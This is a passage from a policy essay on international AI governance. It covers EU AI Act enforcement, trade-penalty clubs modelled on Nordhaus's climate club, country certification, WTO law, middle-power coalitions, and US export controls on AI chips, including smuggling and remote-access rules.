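The Commission learns about most violations from the companies that commit them. OpenAI and Anthropic both told it about their incidents before making them public, officials said in remarks published by Euronext. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen later admitted the Commission had learned of other cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. That is a more serious problem than concealment, because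 fines for misleading answers may make a company more honest but cannot make it report an incident it has not noticed.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check these declarations itself, including how much compute a developer used and how well its model performed in tests.

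The European Commission can also get information from businesses that build products on a model. They can report the model's provider through the *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which the Commission opened in July. These businesses are well placed to notice missing documentation, but they would rarely know about an accident inside a developer's laboratory.

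Evaluations under Article 92 are a much better remedy. In May 2026, before the Commission had this power, it relied on developers to volunteer access. OpenAI offered it a cybersecurity model, but after four or five meetings with Anthropic it still had no access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The British government's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. The Commission can now demand access under threat of a fine, but it has not announced any evaluation under this power.

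### Who needs whom?

Closing a market puts pressure on a developer only if the developer wants to be in it. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. ChatGPT returned four weeks later with an age check and a form that Europeans could use to object to the use of their data in training. Even one medium-sized country can therefore change a developer's conduct, but these changes cost OpenAI little compared with what postponing a frontier model for six months would cost.

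Developers can also stay away by choice. Google launched its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July. In 2024 Meta released Llama models that could interpret images, but the licence excluded people and companies based in the EU. Some European businesses blame the regulator when this happens. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The EU kept the timetable for general-purpose models but later postponed the rules for AI in high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027.

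Frontier models are particularly hard to refuse because competitors elsewhere will have them. Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană cere acces la Inteligenţa Artificială avansată* reported that Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have access to Mythos while Anthropic was restricting it to selected organisations. He wanted fair competition and protection against misuse. A regulator trying to keep such a model out would face objections from banks that need it to find security flaws in their own software.

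The Economist argued in July 2026 that countries could gain leverage by becoming large customers of American AI companies, which would then lobby Washington against cutting them off. A developer would also lose more revenue if such a country closed its market. But the country would depend more on American AI, and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, asked whether its factories would still run if America cut it off. A threat to close the market is therefore most credible when European customers can switch to another model that meets the rules.

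Keeping a dangerous model out of the European market gives Europeans only partial protection. A criminal in a country where the model is sold can still use it to attack a hospital in Lisbon. Europe gets the full benefit only if the developer changes the model, or at least its security and safeguards, everywhere.

### American pressure

The US government can retaliate against Europe as a whole for enforcing its rules. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. In December, after the fine on X, his trade officials named European companies that might face restrictions in return, including Mistral, SAP and Spotify. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States.

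In July 2026 the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large platforms. Trump responded by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies and warning that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. Bloomberg expects formal AI proceedings to raise tensions again.

The Commission has fined American companies despite these threats, but the threats may have affected the timing and the amounts. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and the fine on Google was roughly a fortieth of that maximum. If the Commission imposed a similar fraction of the maximum under the AI Act, the €1.2 billion in the example would shrink to about €30 million, which a frontier developer would hardly notice. There may be good legal reasons for a small fine, and nobody outside the Commission can tell how much American pressure contributed.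 But developers can see that fines tend to fall far below the legal limit, and they will plan accordingly.

### Do European rules spread?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the tendency of companies to follow EU rules worldwide. She argued that it depends partly on whether a company can cheaply make a separate version for Europe. Apple put USB-C sockets on its new iPhones everywhere in 2023, ahead of an EU deadline, because making two kinds of phone would have been wasteful. But when EU law required Apple to allow rival app stores, it allowed them only in the EU, since software is easy to vary by country. Companies also responded differently to Europe's new data protection law in 2018. Microsoft extended the law's main rights to consumers worldwide, while Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American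 ones.

Frontier AI has features of both cases. Training a second model just for Europe would be extremely expensive, so any changes a developer makes in training will probably reach everyone. Security improvements probably will too, because weights stolen in California can be used anywhere. But a developer can easily vary content filters, features and launch dates by country, as Meta's licence showed. The Act is therefore more likely to influence how developers test and protect their models than to delay a release in the United States.

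There is little direct evidence that this influence has made frontier models safer. The companies that signed the Code test their models for dangerous capabilities and publish safety policies that apply worldwide. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published such policies by the end of 2023, before the Act became law. The Code may have helped by making those policies harder to abandon.

### Models that anyone can download

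Withdrawing an open-weight model from the market does little to stop its use, since people keep the copies they have saved. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But Italians could still download the weights of DeepSeek's main model and run them on their own hardware or through another company's service. A recall under Article 93 would have the same limitation.

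Regulators can still make dangerous open-weight models harder to find. On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 7% of turnover. That day the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep "nudification" apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Similar pressure on app stores, cloud companies and websites that host weights would reduce casual use of these models. It would not stop a determined criminal with a saved copy. A developer that gives its weights away may also earn so little in Europe that losing the market would hardly hurt it.

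## Could a group of countries use trade penalties to bring others in?

A government that closes its market to an AI system gives its own people some protection, but developers can still build the system abroad. Reducing that risk requires regulation by the developer's own government, which has little reason to act. Strict rules would slow down its own companies while mostly protecting people in other countries. Each country therefore hopes to benefit from other countries' rules without restricting its own companies, which economists call free-riding.

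William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize in 2018 for his work on climate change, blamed free-riding for the failure of the Kyoto Protocol in *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The United States never ratified the agreement and Canada withdrew from it, and neither was penalized. Nordhaus proposed a club instead, whose members share the cost of something they value and exclude anyone who doesn't pay. A tennis club can do this by keeping non-members off its courts, but no country can be excluded from the benefits of a stable climate, or of a world in which no AI system has helped to start an epidemic. Members therefore have to tie the agreement to something they can withhold, which in Nordhaus's proposal is trade.

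### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, modelled which countries would join a club whose members agree on a minimum price for emitting a ton of carbon dioxide. Each member would enforce the price at home and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10%. He looked for stable groups, in which no region would do better by joining or leaving.

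Without a tariff, the only stable groups did very little to cut emissions. At the lower carbon prices, tariffs of a few percent brought in all or nearly all the regions. At a carbon price of $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff left many regions outside, because joining cost more than paying the tariff. A small penalty can therefore support a modest agreement, but a demanding agreement needs a much larger penalty.

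The model leaves out retaliation. Nordhaus wanted governments to amend world trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid outsiders from retaliating. An AI club would have to start without that protection.

### One country's choice

Suppose a medium-sized country has a growing AI industry. Joining an AI club would cost it $3 billion a year in tests, inspections and delayed products. The reduction in risk from its stricter rules would be worth $10 billion a year to the world, but only $0.5 billion of that would go to its own people. The country would lose $2.5 billion a year by joining, so it stays out, even though the world would gain $7 billion a year if it joined.

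Now let the club charge a tariff. If C is the cost of joining, H the benefit at home, X the country's exports to members and r the tariff rate, and if its exporters bear the whole tariff, the country joins when

H + r × X > C.

Suppose joining the club would cost a country $2.5 billion a year. If the country sells $60 billion of goods a year to members, any tariff above about 4.2% makes joining cheaper than staying out. At 5%, staying out costs $3 billion. But if the club has only a few members, which buy $20 billion of the country's goods, the tariff has to exceed 12.5%. A club is therefore weakest when it is new, and each country that joins increases the pressure on those still outside.

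The club could instead ban only the country's AI products. Suppose the country sells $4 billion of these a year to members and a quarter of that is profit. The ban would cost it $1 billion a year, so it would stay out. A small tariff on everything can therefore be a stronger threat than a total ban on AI products. The ban may be the stronger threat to a country like the United States, whose AI companies earn a lot abroad, but joining would also cost it far more if its leaders believed they were in a race.

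### Certifying countries instead of companies

The best-developed plan for an AI club relies on bans. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes jurisdictional certification, an international finding that a country's AI rules and enforcement meet a common standard.

Governments would first agree on minimum rules. For example, each country might have to license any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk), any company training such models, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Each government would put the rules into its own law and inspect its own companies. An International AI Organization would then check whether each country's laws matched the agreed rules and whether its regulator could enforce them. If so, it would certify the country, but not individual companies or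 models.

Members would enforce the standard at their borders. They would bar imports of goods with AI from uncertified countries anywhere in their supply chains, including chatbots trained in those countries and products developed with those chatbots. Members could also refuse to export AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to these countries.

An optional rule would make the penalties more reliable by requiring countries to adopt the trade restrictions in order to be certified. Without this rule, each member would prefer that others bear the cost of punishing an outsider, so free-riding would return inside the club. A member that kept trading with outsiders would then risk losing its certification. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the rule could also make the club fragile. If a country with a very large market left, the remaining members would have much less reason to stay, and others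 might follow.

This plan still needs an international body, though a weaker one than the agencies that some governments want. Its inspectors would not need to enter a frontier developer's laboratories, where they might learn secrets useful to a rival country, and it would impose no penalties itself. Poorer countries could ask it to inspect companies on their behalf. But its judgement would depend on what national regulators found and were willing to reveal. The United States, home to most frontier developers, also has no federal licensing system for the organisation to certify, so it would be the first country to fail unless Congress created one.

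*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists getting countries to participate among the main challenges for any body that sets AI standards. Trade penalties are one answer, and countries have tried them in other fields.

### The record in ozone, banking and aviation

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. From 1 January 1990, its *Article 4* (published by the UN Environment Programme) required members to ban imports of the main chemicals from any country outside the treaty. The ban was meant to stop manufacturers from moving their factories to non-members, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. The treaty had 170 members by 2000 and, according to the World Trade Organization, ratification became universal in 2009.

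It is hard to say how much of this the trade ban achieved. In 1990 the members also set up a fund to help developing countries, which already had extra time to comply, switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after holding out for such help. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, called the treaty "remarkably particular", a warning against expecting the same elsewhere. Only a few companies made CFCs, and some of them could profit by selling the replacements. Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have no safer substitute that they would be happy to sell instead.

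Even this treaty did not prevent smuggling, which had reached an estimated 10 to 20% of legal trade by 2005, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group (EIA, 2025). Large outsiders can also negotiate their way around such bans. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste restricts trade with outsiders (*Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, 2023). The United States never ratified it, but still trades waste with many members under separate agreements that the convention permits.

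The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering, has no treaty and imposes no fines. Its members assess countries against 40 recommendations and put those with weak controls on a public "grey" list, or a "black" list in the worst cases. Foreign banks then examine payments from these countries more closely or refuse them. International Monetary Fund economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. Pakistan spent four years on the grey list and passed a series of laws to get off it.

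Trager and colleagues cite the FATF's own figures, in which the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is good evidence that lists can get governments to change their laws, but much weaker evidence that less money was laundered, which Trager and colleagues acknowledge is very hard to measure. In an AI club, a government might similarly pass a model AI law, get its certificate and then carry out no inspections.

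The task force has also been cautious with powerful countries. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but did not put Russia on either list in the following years, despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

The closest existing example of certifying countries is in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines. Individual countries then decide whose planes to admit. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs its own assessments and can keep out airlines from countries that fall short. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, whose airlines could keep their existing American routes but not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023.

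Mexico's case is better evidence than the worldwide fall in accidents that Trager and colleagues cite, from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous increase in passengers. Better engines, radar and pilot training would have prevented many crashes under any system of ratings. Aviation is also an easier case than AI. An unsafe airline kills its own passengers and loses customers, so governments already have good reasons to supervise it.

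Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most treaties fail to produce their intended effects but that those on trade and finance do much better. This doesn't show that a safety treaty with a trade penalty attached would work as well, because most of the successful treaties were themselves about trade and finance. The review did find, however, that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice likely to help.

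### Tracing AI inside goods

A customs laboratory can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but it cannot test a car to find out whether engineers used an uncertified model to design its brakes. The Montreal Protocol's members faced a milder version of this problem. The original text of UNEP's *Article 4* required them to list products that contained the chemicals and ban those as well. They also considered banning products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, but concluded in 1993 that this was not feasible. The treaty could work without covering those products, but a similar exemption for goods made with AI could soon include most software, medicines and advertising.

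Trager and colleagues point to chain-of-custody audits, which the timber trade uses to follow wood from a certified forest to a shop. These audits work because each sale of a log leaves a record. But an engineer can ask a chatbot for help without leaving any record in the product. Open-weight models are even harder to trace, since a company in a certified country can download one from an uncertified country, adapt it and sell the result under its own name. Many companies outside China already build on Chinese open-weight models.

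A workable ban would probably cover only models, online services and products with a built-in model, such as a phone with an AI assistant. Sellers could declare which model they used and face fines for lying, and employees could report false declarations. Such a ban would be much easier to enforce, but it would cover less trade, and the country in the example above would ignore it. Nordhaus's tariff needs no tracing because it taxes all goods equally, but it is much harder to defend in law.

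### Would world trade law allow it?

Under WTO rules, a member must normally treat goods from all other members alike and must not treat imports worse than its own products. An AI club would deliberately break the equal-treatment rule, so it would need an exception. Trager and colleagues note that how far these rules apply to AI is debatable. A model that customers use over the internet is probably a service, and services fall under a separate agreement with similar exceptions.

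Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) permits measures necessary to protect human life or health, as long as they aren't used for arbitrary discrimination or disguised protection for domestic industry. WTO judges decide whether a measure is necessary by considering how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how severely it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect AI controls to pass this test if they are effective. An import ban may have trouble meeting that condition, because it would contribute less to safety if it missed most of the products made with uncertified AI.

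An older case about shrimp suggests that certification could be lawful. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. The WTO's appeals court ruled in 1998 that the aim was legitimate, under another part of Article XX, but that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, because it demanded essentially its own rules from every country and negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then began to accept different programmes that worked about as well, and in 2001 the court upheld the revised ban. An AI club could probably certify countries too, if it judged their results and gave all of them a fair chance to qualify. A tariff on a country's wine and steel because of its AI laws would be much harder to defend.

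Under Article XXI, a government may take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Governments long treated this as each country's own decision. In 2019, a WTO panel ruling on a dispute between Ukraine and Russia disagreed, holding that the clause Russia relied on applies only during a war or another emergency in international relations. It is unclear whether the danger from an unregulated AI developer would qualify. The United States rejects the panel's view and maintains that each country judges its own security interests, so it would find it hard to object if the club made the same argument.

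Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers product standards, a government can much more easily defend a technical rule that follows an international standard. Trager and colleagues suggest that their proposed organisation could write such a standard. But a few allies could not simply declare their own rules international. In 2012 the WTO's appeals court refused to treat a dolphin-protection scheme as an international standard because countries could join only by invitation. An AI club would therefore do well to admit any country that meets its conditions.

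In practice, trade law may not restrain either side much. The World Trade Organization's appeals court has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments. A government that loses before a panel can therefore often prevent a final ruling by appealing. Direct retaliation would be a greater risk to the club's members than a lawsuit.

### Middle powers and their markets

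Most of the governments now asking for stricter AI rules are middle powers, countries with some economic weight that are neither the United States nor China. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes an October 2026 proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, published in Project Syndicate. They suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on mandatory testing before release and independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities and incident reports, and agree on red lines for frontier development. LaForge and Orr want them to have a common agenda ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

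This is simpler than certifying countries. The condition applies to companies, as it does under the EU's AI Act, so nobody has to judge a foreign government. An American developer could qualify even if the United States stayed outside the group. A group would also have more leverage than the EU alone. The developer in the earlier example stood to lose €8 billion a year in revenue by leaving the EU. If the other countries supplied another 15% of its €40 billion turnover, refusing the tests would put €14 billion a year at risk.

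Every member of the group would have to keep the condition, however. If the developer refused and left all these markets, the first government to drop the condition would give its own businesses a tool that their competitors lacked. Governments would be less tempted to do this under a rule like the one Trager and colleagues suggest, in which a member that admits an untested model loses its own privileges.

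Who may join also matters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coalition of democracies. A Lowy Institute article, which Huxiu's *国际AI治理，区域国家集团在中美狭缝之间先达成了共识* (2026) summarises in Chinese, objects that governments would first have to argue about whether countries such as Turkey and India count as democracies. The joint statement of September 2026 avoided this argument, and its signatories include non-democracies such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, as Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) points out. A club that asks only for tests and audits could also avoid the argument.

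The Lowy article recommends regional trade agreements, which have fewer parties and under which a country that breaks the terms can lose trade benefits. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations is adding AI provisions to one such agreement, on digital trade. This seems a promising way to make rules binding, but the article's example of binding terms, from an agreement between Singapore and Australia, covers data flows. Limits on frontier models would be much harder to agree on.

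### Dependence and retaliation

Middle powers buy a lot of AI but produce little frontier AI. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that an adviser said at a June meeting of AI policy specialists in Ottawa that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development. The adviser took this as a reason to build a coalition.

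Others draw more modest conclusions. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that these countries work together to keep some choice and bargaining power while avoiding a confrontation with either superpower. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that safety advocates should focus on these countries' national interests instead of global governance. The two aims overlap more than he suggests, because a country that can switch suppliers is also better able to refuse an unsafe one. But the cheapest replacements for American models are often Chinese open-weight models, which might fail the same tests.

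A government that closes its market to American models deprives its own companies of them, and the US government can cut off that access first. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how US government action took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days in June. The United States can also restrict hardware. In November it imposed extra licensing requirements for advanced AI chips on Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to the Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. That rule was aimed at Chinese access to computing power, but a similar one could punish a country for joining an AI club, and Brazil is on LaForge and Orr's list.

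Some middle powers have leverage because advanced chip production depends on Dutch machines and South Korean memory. Forethought, a research group, describes a possible bargain in which allies keep supplying the United States with chips in return for access to frontier AI. The United States might break the deal once its AI was powerful enough that it no longer needed the allies, so Forethought suggests that they could demand kill switches that would destroy American data centres if that happened. It is hard to imagine an American president agreeing to this, and a threat to stop supplying chips would be much less effective once the United States had stockpiled enough of them.

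## Do export controls on chips restrain AI development?

Very few companies can do each step in the supply chain for advanced AI chips, which includes the Dutch machines and South Korean memory that give some middle powers leverage. Since October 2022 the United States has used this scarcity of suppliers to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. The controls have deprived Chinese developers of a lot of computing power. But US officials designed them to preserve an American lead, so they don't limit how much compute an American developer may use at home or what it may build.

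### Who makes the chips

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips that train frontier models but owns no chip factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of these chips. It prints circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells machines that use it. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make almost all of this memory.

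No country controls the whole chip supply chain, so to enforce its export controls the United States needs either its allies' help or a way to apply American law to those allies' companies. China has its own companies at most steps, but they are well behind. Huawei designs AI chips, and SMIC makes them without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which the Dutch government has never let ASML ship to China. SMIC's older machines have to print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and ruins more chips.

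### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods, software and technology that need a licence for certain destinations. Whether an AI chip is on the list depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023, does about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so

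TPP ≈ 1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

Chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more need a licence for export to China, as do some weaker chips. Officials review each application under a stated policy. A "presumption of denial" means they will almost always refuse, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open.

BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions. Anyone supplying them needs a BIS licence for goods on its control list, and often for any American goods. The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Since nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, the rule covers most of the world's advanced chips. In 2020 BIS applied it to Huawei, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips. In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to more foreign-made goods and added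 high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the control list, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

A civil fine for violating the controls can reach twice the value of the transaction, and a criminal conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison. By the deterrence condition, if a dealer makes a 30% profit on an illegal shipment, a fine of twice the shipment's value deters the dealer only if the chance of paying it exceeds 15%. In 2025 BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, so the real chance may well have been below 15%.

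### The rules since 2022

The first rules, issued on 7 October 2022, covered chips that were both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon began selling versions with slower connections to China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips, then built on V3 to make R1, the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025.

In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection test with one based on a chip's performance per unit of area. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop resale to China, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip weak enough to fall outside the new limits. The Trump administration required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, reversed course in July, and in August agreed to license sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

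Meanwhile, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for chip exports worldwide, with few limits for close allies, quotas for most other countries and a near-total ban for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration replaced the rule eighteen months later.

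On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra (2026). The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if they also met a limit on memory speed. It capped shipments to China at half the number sold for use in the United States.

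China bought few of Nvidia's H200 chips. By May the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). But reportedly none had arrived, because the Chinese authorities restricted purchases, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In the quarter ending in July, H200 sales to China were less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue, 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) reported. In the next quarter, licensed sales of the H200 and related chips reached $2.4 billion, about 2% of Nvidia's total revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason,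 but Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before.

Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters figures in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because that many chips would be worth $15 billion at an assumed $25,000 each, and Nvidia reported at most $3.3 billion of licensed sales over the two quarters. Nvidia may not have counted the waiting chips as sold, or the estimate may be too high.

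### Computing power for rent

A company can train a model on chips it rents. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips after the first controls, and how data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies. This appeared to be legal. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

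In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted the renting of advanced chips to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), was released on 16 November and took effect three days later. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre in any country now needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to such companies. A data centre that starts renting to them after buying its chips also needs a licence. Data centres already doing so had 90 days to get one, until mid-February 2027. Systems that only recommend products or content, as online shops and social media do, are exempt.

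"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is a strict limit for frontier work, because 750 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about thirteen months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The rule also makes breaches easier to detect. Chip sellers must obtain information about the data centre's customers and who controls them. If the data centre refuses, the law presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A data centre that hides its customers therefore risks losing its supply of chips. The Commerce Department also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing against countries that tolerate evasion. An AI club would need similar trade penalties,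 but these punish countries for letting compute reach China, regardless of how safely their own developers behave.

The rule may not survive a lawsuit. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. BIS now argues that its October 2023 rule already covered chips bought for a data centre whose main user was a Chinese company, and it wants past violators to report themselves. A company that relied on the earlier advice could reasonably object.

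It is even more doubtful that officials will use the powers they have. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, has faced scrutiny over whether it helped divert Nvidia chips to China, though it says it complies with the law. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies wanted to blacklist the company but the Commerce Department had not. The Treasury and the National Security Council then directed the drafting of the new rule, which the Commerce Department has to enforce.

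### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States also wants its partners to guard the supply chain. On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced that the United States had signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, all participants in Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains. The signatories agreed to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies and to protect ports, energy and computer networks, according to VOA (2026). China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

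The Netherlands and Taiwan, home to the most important chipmaking machines and factories, did not sign the declaration. Not all the partners that signed gained easier access to chips. The next day's rule required licences for most advanced chips going to Singapore, because BIS considered the risk of diversion too high. Holland & Knight add that the UAE also needs licences, except for dealings among preapproved companies, and that Israeli chip designers without prior approval face immediate disruption. The declaration also aims only to keep technology out of the wrong hands, so a signatory could honour it fully even if its own developers did no safety testing.

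### Smuggling and prosecutions

In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied on press investigations and other scattered evidence because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. A month later, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At about $30,000 a chip, that is more than 33,000 chips a quarter, an annual rate close to the median estimate.

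Prosecutors have brought some large smuggling cases. On 8 December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Trump announced the same day that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over a scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers, some of which allegedly ended up in China. If the allegations are true, the higher estimates of smuggling are quite plausible.

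Smuggling on this scale weakens the controls, but they still have an effect. Smuggled chips cost more, come without the manufacturer's support and are harder to assemble into one large cluster. That probably matters more for training a frontier model than for running a finished one.

### Are Chinese developers short of chips?

Chinese developers say the controls restrain them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American companies within three to five years at 20% or less.

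These people may have wanted the US government to relax the controls, so they had some reason to stress the shortage. But other evidence also suggests a shortage. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less than planned that year because it could not get enough AI chips, and a company gains little from telling shareholders that. In its technical report on V3.2 the following month, DeepSeek also attributed gaps in the model's knowledge to a smaller training budget.

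Chinese factories cannot yet make enough AI chips to replace those blocked by export controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was shipping millions. Some outside estimates for Huawei were several times higher, partly because it had stockpiled processors that TSMC made for another Chinese company, apparently without knowing they would go to Huawei. BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which gave chip factories and packaging companies new procedures for checking their customers. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, concluded in 2025 that Huawei's main bottleneck was high-bandwidth memory, which BIS had restricted in December 2024.

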